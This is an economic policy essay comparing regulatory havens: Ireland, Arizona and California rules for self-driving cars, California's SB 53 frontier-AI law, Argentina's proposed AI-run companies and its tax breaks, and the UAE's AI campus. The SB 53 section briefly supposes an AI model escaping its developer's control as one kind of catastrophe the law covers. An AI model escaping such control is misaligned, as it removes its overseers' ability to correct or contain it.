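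Ireland's history also suggests that low tax was not enough. By the mid-1980s it had taxed exporters lightly or not at all for about thirty years, yet unemployment was around 17%. Its long boom began only in the following decade, when the 10% rate for manufacturers was already more than ten years old. The more recent changes were the single market, larger EU grants, a series of national wage agreements and a better-educated workforce.

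## Arizona and California: self-driving cars and AI laboratories

American states make a closer comparison than Ireland and Puerto Rico. Companies can move between them without visas, customs checks or a new currency, and the same federal law applies in all of them. The federal government sets vehicle safety standards, while each state decides who may operate self-driving cars on its roads. Arizona has imposed very few conditions since 2015. California has required permits since 2014, and in 2025 it passed a safety law for developers of the most advanced AI models.

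### Arizona's invitation to Uber

On 25 August 2015, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed an executive order on self-driving cars. The order told state agencies to support the cars on public roads and created a committee to advise them, according to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. Companies did not have to apply to anyone, and cars could run as long as someone, in the car or elsewhere, could direct them if necessary, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

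In California, a company had to train its operators, test in controlled conditions first, and keep an operator in the car who was either driving or watching closely. It had to report crashes and, once a year, how often the system had disengaged. It could not charge passengers.

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it needed none because an operator sat behind the wheel. California revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved the fleet to Arizona, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration* (2016). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed the cars "with open arms and wide open roads", as International Business Times UK reported. The state's transport department advertised the absence of special permits in its *Statement on Uber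 relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) and hoped more companies would follow.

The Californian permit cost only $150, and about 20 companies already had one. Arizona's looser rules therefore helped Uber mostly by sparing it conditions and public reports, an advantage not large enough to keep it out of California for long. Uber later obtained the permit it had refused, and let it lapse in March 2018, according to KJZZ (2018), a Phoenix radio station. By January 2019 California had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator in the car, although some experts had told the Los Angeles Times that the dispute could damage the state's future as a centre for the technology.

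### The crash in Tempe

On 1 March 2018 Ducey issued a second order, which set terms for cars with nobody inside. A company had to confirm in writing that such a car complied with federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a safe condition if its system failed, and was registered and insured. The company had 60 days from the start of testing to send the statement, and Arizona had no process for checking it. Cars with an operator inside needed no statement.

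Seventeen days later, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix. The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking. It had also earlier cut the staff in each car from two to one. The operator was looking at her phone until about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

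The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors.

Stricter rules might not have prevented Uber's crash in Arizona. California also required only one operator, and Uber already banned its operators from using phones while the car was moving. Uber rarely checked that they obeyed, and a reviewer could have asked how it did so. But Cruise had Californian permits when one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. The NTSB noted in 2019 that nobody had thoroughly studied whether any state's testing rules improved safety, and one crash in Arizona is too little evidence to tell.

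Ducey suspended Uber's tests on 26 March 2018. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2018), he called the crash an "unquestionable failure" to meet his expectation that companies put public safety first. The rules didn't change for other companies, which could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had when the NTSB issued its report in November 2019. The NTSB recommended that the state require applications for testing and have experts review them. Instead, a 2021 law made much of the 2018 order permanent, according to ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

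Uber closed its Arizona operation in May 2018 and laid off 300 people there, most of whom had supervised the cars, according to CNN (2018). Its engineering centres were in Pittsburgh and San Francisco. Uber returned to public roads that December in Pennsylvania, with two operators per car and a top speed of 25 miles an hour.

By then Pennsylvania had published testing guidance, which officials said the Tempe crash had strongly influenced. The state's permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there had applied for one, and officials told the NTSB that companies valued it as a stamp of approval. A state with light rules could not offer them that approval, and Arizona's lack of conditions had brought it at most 300 Uber jobs for about 17 months.

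### Waymo's first paid service

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has stayed in Arizona much longer. It began carrying early riders around Phoenix in 2017. On 5 December 2018 it opened its first commercial service there to a few hundred people, with a safety driver on every ride, according to Automotive Fleet's *Waymo Rolls Out First Phase of Commercial Autonomous Ride-Hailing* (2018). In October 2020 Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, became the first city where the public could ride with no human operator in the car, according to Waymo's *The Places You’ll Go* (2022).

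California's testing permits banned fares even with an operator in the car, so they would have ruled out the 2018 service. The state did not let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023, nearly three years after the driverless service began in Chandler.

Arizona's regulatory advantage over California thus shrank mainly because California loosened its rules. Texas, by contrast, has tightened its rules. In 2017 it barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars and required no state permit, but under a 2025 law, companies need state authorisation to run driverless cars commercially.

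### Fleets and engineers in 2026

By September 2026 Waymo had more than 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities and provided over 500,000 rides a week, according to MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 rides in California that month, or about 357,000 a week, based on trip counts published by the state's regulator. That leaves roughly 143,000 a week in other states.

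The trip figures in the table are estimates that divide these two totals among cities by fleet size. The vehicle counts and service areas are Bloomberg figures reported in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). The job openings are July figures from the recruitment tracker TrueUp.

| Waymo in 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Phoenix | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | over 1,200 | over 500 | about 500 |
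| Area served, square miles | over 330 | 350 | about 310 |
| Estimated trips per week | 200,000 | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| Job openings | 291 of 380 | not a leading location | not a leading location |

The trip estimates for Phoenix and Texas are probably too low, because Waymo's national figure is a rounded minimum. They also depend on cars in Phoenix being as busy as cars in Miami. Fleet size is an imperfect measure of use, since Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles from July to September without a passenger. Still, only a large error would put Phoenix ahead of the Bay Area.

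Austin has more than 300 of the Texas vehicles and Dallas has 100, and the San Antonio service opened to everyone only in October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The table leaves out Tesla, which also sells driverless rides in Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to CFi.CN's *Waymo机器人出租车扩张加速 覆盖14城领先特斯拉* (2026).

The driverless service in Phoenix covered about 50 square miles at first, according to Axios' *Waymo speeds across America*, and now covers about seven times as much. Even so, Phoenix has only about an eighth of Waymo's vehicles. That share could change quickly, since DiMauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027.

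Waymo's engineering is much more geographically concentrated than its driving. The Bay Area had 77% of the Waymo openings that TrueUp listed, followed by New York and London, and over half of all the listed openings were for software engineers. TrueUp may miss many jobs for technicians and depot staff, since Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Waymo have?* counts 851 openings in 2026, more than twice TrueUp's number. If so, TrueUp understates Phoenix's position for jobs in general, but probably not for engineering.

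Waymo's buildings show the same division of work. Its centre in Chandler had 60,000 square feet by 2018 and housed technicians, dispatchers and customer support, according to Waymo's *Expanding our footprint in Arizona* (2019). In 2022 the company added 170,000 square feet of offices in Mountain View, California, where it is based, according to The Real Deal's *Waymo grows Mountain View HQ on 170K sf office sublease* (2022). It did not take its first Phoenix-area office, of about 40,000 square feet, until January 2026, according to Hoodline's *Waymo Plants First Valley Office Flag In Tempe Tower* (2026).

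Self-driving trucks show a similar split. Aurora, which took over Uber's self-driving unit, is based in Pittsburgh but began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, when California still banned driverless trucks of that size.

Permissive rules influenced where companies tested cars and first sold rides, but had little visible effect on where they employed engineers. Waymo kept its engineers in the Bay Area while it could not sell driverless rides there. Permits apply to cars on public roads, so the people who write the software can work in another state.

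### Weather, streets and customers

Rules were only one of Waymo's reasons for choosing Phoenix. Tech Brew's *Why some robotaxi companies are looking for their Goldilocks cities* (2022) lists friendly regulation alongside a growing population, a lack of snow and ice, and roads that were challenging but manageable. A Waymo public affairs manager in Arizona gave similar reasons in AZ Big Media's *How Chandler became the center of the self driving cars industry*, and added that state and local officials had been welcoming. A company has reason to praise its hosts, so we can't tell from such statements how much the rules mattered.

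Weather explains Waymo's preference for Phoenix over Detroit better than its preference for Phoenix over California. Smart Cities Dive pointed out in March 2018 that Arizona and California both had mild weather and well-kept roads, but California had far more restrictions.

Road layout is a stronger rival explanation. Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster* argues that the Phoenix suburbs have wide streets and few pedestrians or cyclists, whereas the densest parts of San Francisco are among the hardest places for the software. Waymo might have started in Chandler even if both states had had the same law. But California also has easy suburbs, such as those around Sacramento and San Jose, where Waymo could not have charged for rides in 2018. Waymo probably began in a suburb because of the streets, and the difference in state rules helps explain why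 it chose one in Arizona.

Once both states allowed paid driverless rides, customer demand seems to have mattered more than rules. The Bay Area and Phoenix service areas are almost the same size, but the Bay Area service has more than twice as many vehicles. San Francisco is more densely populated than Phoenix, and it has expensive parking and many visitors without a car.

Much of the work that remains in Phoenix would exist there even if the city had not started early. Robotaxis need cleaning, charging and repairs close to their passengers, so every city with a service gets some of these jobs. Denver and Tampa got theirs in 2026, though neither was an early starter.

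Waymo has also invested in two Arizona sites. At a plant in Mesa, it and the car-parts company Magna fit self-driving equipment to vehicles, and Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025) announced plans for over 2,000 more cars. In June 2026 Waymo paid $220m for a 5,458-acre test site in Surprise, north-west of Phoenix, according to The Real Deal's *Waymo drives into $220M land buy outside Phoenix* (2026). Chrysler had used the site as a proving ground (Vanek, *Waymo buys Phoenix-area testing grounds*, 2026).

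Both are real activity, and they make it more expensive for Waymo to leave. They may also be partly a result of its long experience in the area. But California doesn't require a permit for tests on private land either, so Arizona's road rules can't be the main reason to put a private test site there. Cheap land and reliable sunshine are more likely reasons.

### What SB 53 requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers of such models whose yearly revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500m.

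These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it protects the model from theft. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1bn of damage because a model does something such as help with a biological weapon, run a cyberattack or escape its developer's control.

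When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m per violation from large developers.

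Companies do not need a licence or an outside audit, and the state does not approve models before release. Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, to hire outside auditors and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, or risk being sued. OpenAI opposed the bill, warning it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

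### Who has left California?

Most leading American AI developers were in the Bay Area when Newsom signed SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park. The governor's office said at the time that California had 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. It also cited Stanford University's AI Index, in which California had 15.7% of American AI job postings in 2024 and Texas had 8.8%.

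None of these four companies has moved its headquarters out of the state in response to the law. Anthropic had endorsed the bill before it passed. The law did not deter investors either. In February 2026, the second month it applied, Anthropic raised $30bn and OpenAI announced $110bn of new funding.

Those sums are a poor measure of activity in California because AI companies spend much of their money on data centres elsewhere. OpenAI's first very large site is in Abilene, Texas, and in November 2025 Anthropic announced $50bn of data centres, beginning in Texas and New York. Developers choose these sites mainly for electricity, land and speed of construction. As with self-driving cars, the equipment is spreading to other states while much of the research stays in the Bay Area.

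The best-known departures, those of Elon Musk's companies, began before SB 53. The carmaker Tesla moved its headquarters to Austin in 2021, after Musk complained of expensive housing and little room to grow in the Bay Area. In July 2024 he said that he would move the rocket company SpaceX and the social network X to Texas too. He said the final straw was a new California law that bars schools from requiring staff to tell parents about a pupil's gender identity. Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of SpaceX in February 2026, so a leading AI developer now has a parent company based in Texas.

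AI safety rules probably did not cause these moves, because Musk publicly supported SB 1047, the tougher bill. Not all the engineers followed the headquarters, either. Tesla opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023, and xAI also set up its main offices there. When xAI objected to another Californian law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data, it sued the state.

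Tax has prompted other moves. In late 2025 a health workers' union proposed a one-off 5% tax on the wealth of billionaires living in California on 1 January 2026. A person with $100bn would owe $5bn, a strong incentive to leave. Shortly before 1 January, according to press reports, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, moved companies that manage their personal affairs out of the state. But founders can move to Florida without moving Google's laboratories.

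OpenAI came closest to leaving over regulation. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring, although the company denied planning to leave. The dispute was over charity law, since a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. The attorney general allowed the restructuring the next month and announced that OpenAI had committed to stay in the state. Because of that commitment, its continued presence is weak evidence about the effect of SB 53.

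### A strong cluster or a light law?

These facts can be read in two ways. The first is that the Bay Area is the established core in Baldwin and Krugman's model, and can impose stricter rules than its rivals because companies gain so much from being there. An AI researcher in San Francisco can change employers without moving, and a new company can hire people who have already trained large models. Waymo fits this reading because it kept its headquarters and most of its engineering in California for a decade, under stricter road rules than Arizona's.

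Another interpretation is that SB 53 costs companies too little and is too new to test whether the cluster keeps them in California. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety frameworks before the law required them, so much of the extra work consists of filing reports and meeting deadlines. The maximum penalty is $1m, or 0.2% of the $500m in revenue at which a company counts as large. Young companies, which can move most easily, are exempt from most of the duties until they grow. A laboratory with thousands of employees could hardly have planned and completed a move in the eleven months since the law took effect.

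The second reading is better supported. If complying costs a laboratory a few million dollars a year, even a weak cluster would be enough to keep it, so its decision to stay is weak evidence that the cluster is strong. Waymo's case is also a weak test, because its engineers could stay in California while its cars operated in Arizona. SB 1047 would have been a harder test. Where people start new AI companies over the next several years would be a better measure than where existing ones have their headquarters, because founders have no moving costs.

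### When the law follows the product

A simpler reason for laboratories to stay is that leaving would not free them from SB 53, which applies to companies that develop frontier models and does not limit its duties to those with offices in California. A laboratory that moved to Austin but kept selling to Californians would still have to publish its framework and report incidents. Britain's online gambling duty had the same effect, because bookmakers owed it on bets from British customers wherever the bookmakers were based.

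Suppose a laboratory has $10bn a year in American sales, 12% of them in California (roughly the state's share of the US population), and spends $20m a year complying with SB 53. Moving its headquarters to Texas would save none of the $20m. To have a good chance of escaping the law, it would also have to stop selling in California and lose $1.2bn a year in revenue. R in the staying condition is therefore close to zero for this law, even though Texas has no equivalent.

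It is unclear how far California can enforce the law against a company with no presence in the state. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of the pigs. The ruling suggests that a state can set conditions for products sold within its borders, but it is less clear that California could demand reports on models that a Texas company uses only internally.

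Developers would also escape less regulation by leaving California as other large markets adopt similar rules. New York passed its own law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. The European Union's AI Act also applies to developers based abroad.

Other Californian rules, such as income tax and most employment law, depend on where people live and work. A company or founder can avoid these by moving, which may be why tax comes up much more often than AI safety in accounts of departures.

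Federal law could also close the gap between states, even if no company moves. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law to override them. If Congress passed such a law, Texas would lose whatever advantage it has over California in AI rules, and a laboratory in San Francisco would have even less reason to leave.

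## Argentina and the United Arab Emirates: present bids for AI investment

Most leading American AI laboratories have stayed in or near San Francisco, but the data centres that train and run their models can go almost anywhere with enough electricity. Argentina and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) both want to host them. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, offers a low tax rate and promises to leave AI unregulated. The UAE relies more on state money, energy and an agreement with the United States.

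### Argentina's promise not to regulate

Milei told the US Chamber of Commerce in October 2026 that "we are not going to regulate artificial intelligence", according to ABC News' *Argentina’s Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026). He presents this as an advantage over the European Union and the growing number of US states with AI rules. Visitor logs show that he and his aides have recently met the investor Peter Thiel and representatives of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

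A promise of this kind is easy to withdraw. Argentina holds its next presidential election in October 2027, and a new president could propose an AI law soon afterwards, whereas a company that builds a data centre expects to use it for decades. The government has also sent Congress two bills that would write part of its offer into law. One would create new kinds of company for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), and the other would cut tax on large projects.

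### Who would answer for an AI-run company

The company bill reached Congress on 29 May 2026 and would replace a 1972 law. It would create automated companies and decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), according to *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026). A DAO's members hold digital tokens, and its rules run as software on a blockchain. According to El Cronista, current Argentine law does not provide for companies without people behind them, either as members or as representatives of another company.

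The bill's original version let an AI system run an automated company's operations and make its administrative decisions, and did not require a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). The chapter on DAOs was less radical than many reports suggested. It required administrators to be human and members to prove their identity. A DAO's own assets would pay for any harm its software did, while its administrators would be personally liable for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of their powers or breaking the law. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the agency that supervises companies in Buenos Aires, said in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that the media described more than the bill contained.

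When liability is limited to the company's own assets, victims can recover very little. If a trading agent lost $50m of its customers' money through a company that owned $1m, the customers could recover at most $1m between them unless an administrator had also done something wrong.

Federico Sturzenegger, Argentina's minister for deregulation, told senators there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). Diario Panorama's *La sociedad automatizada es lo que Argentina necesita* (2026) supports the bill as a way to attract digital investment. Senators raised concerns about liability, weak state oversight, money laundering and jobs. Ricardo Nissen, a specialist in company law, called the bill "the consecration of cheating" (ANDigital, *Drástica advertencia por la nueva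 Ley General de Sociedades*, 2026).

The government gave way on 19 August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads Milei's party in the Senate, announced that every automated company would need someone to answer for it. iProfesional quotes her promising that these would be "physical" people, but also proposing a board with at least one legal entity able to control automated systems. A legal entity can be another company, so the change might only move the problem to a second firm with few assets. How much protection victims get will depend on the final wording. Argentina began to tighten its offer before it became law, under pressure from Argentine lawyers and senators rather than foreign governments.

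Even if Congress passes the bill, companies may register in Argentina without doing much work there, as happened with Estonia's cheap crypto licences. The reverse is already common in Argentina's software industry, where firms work in the country but are registered abroad. Globant, a large software firm founded by four Argentines in Buenos Aires, is legally based in Luxembourg but employs thousands of people in Argentina.

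The bill was still in a Senate committee on 20 August, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). It isn't among the eleven items that Milei put on the agenda for Congress's extra session in December, which Política Argentina's *Javier Milei oficializó la convocatoria a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026) lists in full. On 3 December he added two other bills, which would otherwise have had to wait until March, according to Perfil's *Milei sumó a extraordinarias dos proyectos de aliados clave* (2026). The company bill presumably faces the same wait unless Milei adds it too.

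### A 15% tax rate for large projects

The tax bill is closer to becoming law. Argentines call it the "Súper RIGI", after RIGI, a 2024 scheme that gives large investments in industries such as mining, energy and technology a 25% corporate tax rate. The bill would lower the rate to 15% for projects of at least $1bn in AI and other emerging industries. Companies could write off 60% of their investment in the first year and 20% in each of the next two, and could carry losses forward indefinitely, according to El Litoral's *El Senado busca el dictamen del super-Rigi* (2026). The benefits would last 30 years.

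The lower house approved the bill on 24 June by 130 votes to 106, with seven abstentions. The text refers to industries that are "genuinely new" to Argentina but does not specify which companies it is for (Punto Biz, *El Gobierno da otro paso con el Súper Rigi*, 2026). Opponents called the bill a special regime for large corporations (Celichini, *Diputados*, 2026).

In the Senate, the government struggled to gather enough signatures to move the bill out of committee. It agreed to require large data centres to have their own electrical substations and projects to buy a minimum share from local suppliers, according to M24Digital's *Super-RIGI* (2026). On 4 December the amended bill was still before the Senate. Because of the amendments, it must return to the lower house, which plans to vote on 17 December, according to Balza's *Diputados sesionará dos veces a mediados de diciembre* (2026).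 Neither of the two bills is law yet.

### Plans, contracts and construction

Argentina's best-known AI project is a proposed 500-megawatt data centre in Patagonia, the country's cold, thinly populated south. In October 2025 OpenAI and Sur Energy, an energy company, signed a letter of intent for it and put the cost at up to $25bn. Such a letter usually doesn't oblige anyone to build. A year later, the title of AgendAR's *La IA y la Argentina* (2026) summed up the country's progress as a year of a "letter of intent".

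Green Capital, a Polish renewable energy company, also wants to build a $3bn data centre in Patagonia and lease it to large technology firms, but it had no customer in November 2026. Pampa Energía, one of Argentina's largest power companies, is offering gas-fired electricity for a data centre near the Vaca Muerta shale field and is looking for a developer. *OpenAI targets Argentina's freezing Patagonia* (Cawley, 2026) reports that Green Capital and FlexDomes are preparing wind-powered sites of 120 to 3,000 megawatts.

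The table compares these plans with the UAE's campus.

| Project | Announced size | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Sur Energy, Patagonia | $25bn, 500 MW | Letter of intent |
| Green Capital, Patagonia | $3bn | No customer |
| Pampa Energía, near Vaca Muerta | – | Seeking a developer |
| UAE campus, first phase | $30bn, 1,000 MW | Under construction, first 200 MW due in 2026 |
| UAE campus, later phases | 4,000 MW | Under revision |

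Geography explains the interest in Patagonia at least as well as regulation does. Cyprus Mail's *Tech explores Argentina’s Patagonia for mega data centers* (2026) lists cool temperatures, renewable energy, shale gas and empty land. Marta Zlotkowska, who runs Green Capital's international development, told the Associated Press that Patagonia came first in every category in the company's worldwide comparison of sites. She mentioned disputes over grid access in the United States and Europe. But Argentina is behind some of its neighbours as a regional data-centre hub, and they also offer cheap land, renewable power and growing fibre-optic links to American technology companies.

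### What the tax cut is worth

A hypothetical project the size of OpenAI's shows how tax compares with other costs. Suppose it earns $5bn a year before write-offs and has a taxable profit of $1.25bn after ordinary ones. Cutting the tax rate from 25% to 15% would save it $125m a year. Electricity that is $10 cheaper per megawatt-hour would save about $44m if the data centre ran at full power all year. But one extra percentage point of interest on $25bn of borrowing would cost $250m a year, so a premium of about half a point would cancel the tax saving. Argentina has defaulted on its debts many times, most recently in 2020, so lenders may well ask for more than one extra point.

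An early start could be worth more than any of these savings. If a project in Texas had to wait an extra year for a grid connection, building in Patagonia would bring in the first $5bn one year earlier. Argentina would need to have power lines or gas plants ready in time. None of these sums depends on whether Argentina has an AI law.

The tax bill's fast write-offs also reduce what Argentina would receive. The company could deduct its whole $25bn investment within three years and carry forward the losses, which would offset five years of earnings at $5bn a year. By then it would need new chips, which would create new deductions if they qualified for the same treatment. Argentina might therefore collect little corporate tax from the project for a long time.

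Supporters can reasonably reply that empty land in Patagonia generates no corporate tax either. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the same data centre would buy almost $220m of electricity a year, much of it probably from Argentine companies. Rubén Etcheverry, a senior official in the province of Neuquén, where most of Vaca Muerta lies, told the Associated Press that being at "the end of the world" used to be a disadvantage, but that energy shortages elsewhere now bring investors to the region. The income would be worth having even if the data centre closed after ten years, provided the public had not paid for its power lines.

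Wages would add much less than spending on electricity, because data centres employ few people. A staff of 300 earning $40,000 each would cost $12m a year, about a twentieth of the electricity bill. Alan Rocha Varsanyi, a researcher at the environmental group Observatorio Petrolero Sur, objects that the computing capacity would serve OpenAI's needs wherever they arose, not Argentina's. The proposed incentives do not require companies to reserve capacity for local users or disclose how much energy and water they use. Perfil's *Argentinos* (2026) notes that more than a hundred American communities have rejected data centres, and asks how much of the $25bn would stay in Argentina.

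Argentine firms could gain from AI even if nobody builds data centres in Patagonia, because a factory in Córdoba can use a model that runs in Texas. A study by Argentina's main industrial association and the consultancy Accenture, cited in El Cronista, estimated that AI could raise labour productivity by 1.2 percentage points a year. Only one in three industrial companies was investing in AI.

### The UAE's five-gigawatt campus

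The UAE announced its campus in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The original plan was a single ten-square-mile site with a capacity of five gigawatts. That is almost the capacity of the country's Barakah nuclear plant, which produces about a quarter of the UAE's electricity.

G42, an AI company controlled by the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, leads the project. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), its American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. Construction of the first phase, Stargate UAE, began in 2025. This phase will have a capacity of one gigawatt and cost $30bn. Its first 200 megawatts make up 4% of the whole plan's capacity.

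State money makes such a plan possible. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds manage more than $1.5 trillion, so the government can pay for buildings and power stations before customers commit. Green Capital, by contrast, must find a tenant for a project a tenth the size of Stargate UAE. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the first phase will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. That gives the government a use for the campus even if few foreign customers come.

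The UAE also has fairly light AI rules, mostly principles and guidelines instead of a general law like the EU's. But it accepted other restrictions to get American chips, agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

Since October 2023, companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to export the most advanced AI chips to the UAE. The rule did not cover Argentina. In November 2025 the department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and its share of other equipment, they would use about 70 megawatts, which is about a third of the campus's first 200 megawatts and 1.4% of its full five gigawatts. American companies such as Microsoft can get separate licences for their own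 data centres in the UAE, but filling the campus would still take many more approvals.

Argentina has made the more sweeping promise about AI law, but the UAE has the larger project and is already building it. This suggests that money, electricity and access to chips matter more to a data centre than freedom from AI rules, especially since the UAE accepted more restrictions to get access to chips. The two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that regulation is unimportant.

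### War damage and a plan to disperse

The alliance with the United States also exposed the UAE to attack. After American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces released a video in April naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

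Emirati officials began to redesign the campus soon after the attacks started, six people told Reuters. The first phase will probably continue where it is, with more protection against air attack. The rest is likely to become a network of data centres around the country, some underground. Officials are considering putting the most sensitive facilities, such as those with military data, inside mountains in the north and north-east. The new design would also include missile and drone interceptors, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling.

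G42 said work on the campus was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress". Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or how it would affect costs. Using several sites probably raises costs, since each needs its own power connection, security and cooling. It would not necessarily break up a cluster of skilled workers, because engineers can manage several sites from one office in Abu Dhabi.

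Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, called the war an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had marketed themselves as safe. After Switzerland lost banking secrecy, it could still offer private-banking clients political stability, whereas the UAE has to rebuild its reputation for safety while its campus is still under construction. Patagonia is far from any such conflict, which may now count in Argentina's favour.

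### Rules that follow the system to Europe

Argentina can set rules for AI use within its borders, but not in Europe. The EU AI Act applies to anyone who supplies an AI system in the Union, wherever the supplier is based. It also covers suppliers and professional users abroad if the system's output is used in the Union. A company in Buenos Aires that uses AI to rank job applicants for a bank in Madrid therefore falls under the Act, while a developer in Madrid that sells the same software only to Argentine banks mostly falls outside it. In either case, the developer would gain little from moving.

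The Act's fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for most breaches and 7% for banned practices. Europe could not easily collect these fines from a small firm with no assets there, but it could make European customers stop using the firm's product. A large developer such as OpenAI has too much European business to ignore the law.

Copyright leaves a little more room for a haven. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and its preamble says this applies wherever they train the model. But national courts can treat the place of training as decisive. In a British case against Stability AI, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. A country with loose copyright law could therefore offer developers an advantage, and they would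 only have to rent computers there for the months that training takes.

The gap between European and other rules is also changing. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants or assessing borrowers. Most of these duties will begin on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. The duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will begin on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027.

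More US states are adopting AI rules, including California with its safety law, SB 53, so parts of the United States are moving away from Argentina's position while Europe temporarily moves towards it. Europe's postponement helps a developer in Berlin as much as one in Buenos Aires, because both would have had to meet the same duties for European customers. It mainly weakens Milei's argument that companies should leave Europe to escape its rules. The new state laws give him a better argument, but only for activities that a state cannot regulate beyond its borders.

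### Decisions in Washington

The United States has more direct power over both bids than Europe does. It can deny export licences for chips going to the UAE, and it could extend the licence requirement to Argentina. American companies would also be the main customers in both countries.

In November 2026 Trump proposed stopping American firms from building AI data centres abroad (Hale, 2026, *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*). The proposal is not law, and its effect would depend on the wording. If Washington banned only construction, OpenAI could still rent computers from G42 or a developer in Patagonia. If it also banned renting, Argentina and the UAE would lose most of the customers they are trying to attract. Antigua similarly lost American gamblers because of American decisions, without changing its own law.

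The proposal also shows the risk of relying on diplomacy. Trump's administration had backed the UAE campus eighteen months earlier. Milei is one of Trump's closest foreign allies, and Argentina's December agenda includes a bill to strengthen the two countries' alliance. Crusoe, which helped build OpenAI's largest site in Texas, has sought talks with Argentine energy officials about investments that the US government would support. Such ties may win an exemption, but neither Trump nor Milei can guarantee that their successors will keep it.

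### Which assets could hold a cluster

How much remains in a host country after its advantage ends depends on what the companies have put there.

| Asset | How it could leave | Typical life |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A copy over a network | Until a better model replaces them |
| Chips | Shipment, where US rules allow it | About five years |
| Buildings and grid links | They cannot move | Decades, with refits |
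| Researchers | A job elsewhere | A career |

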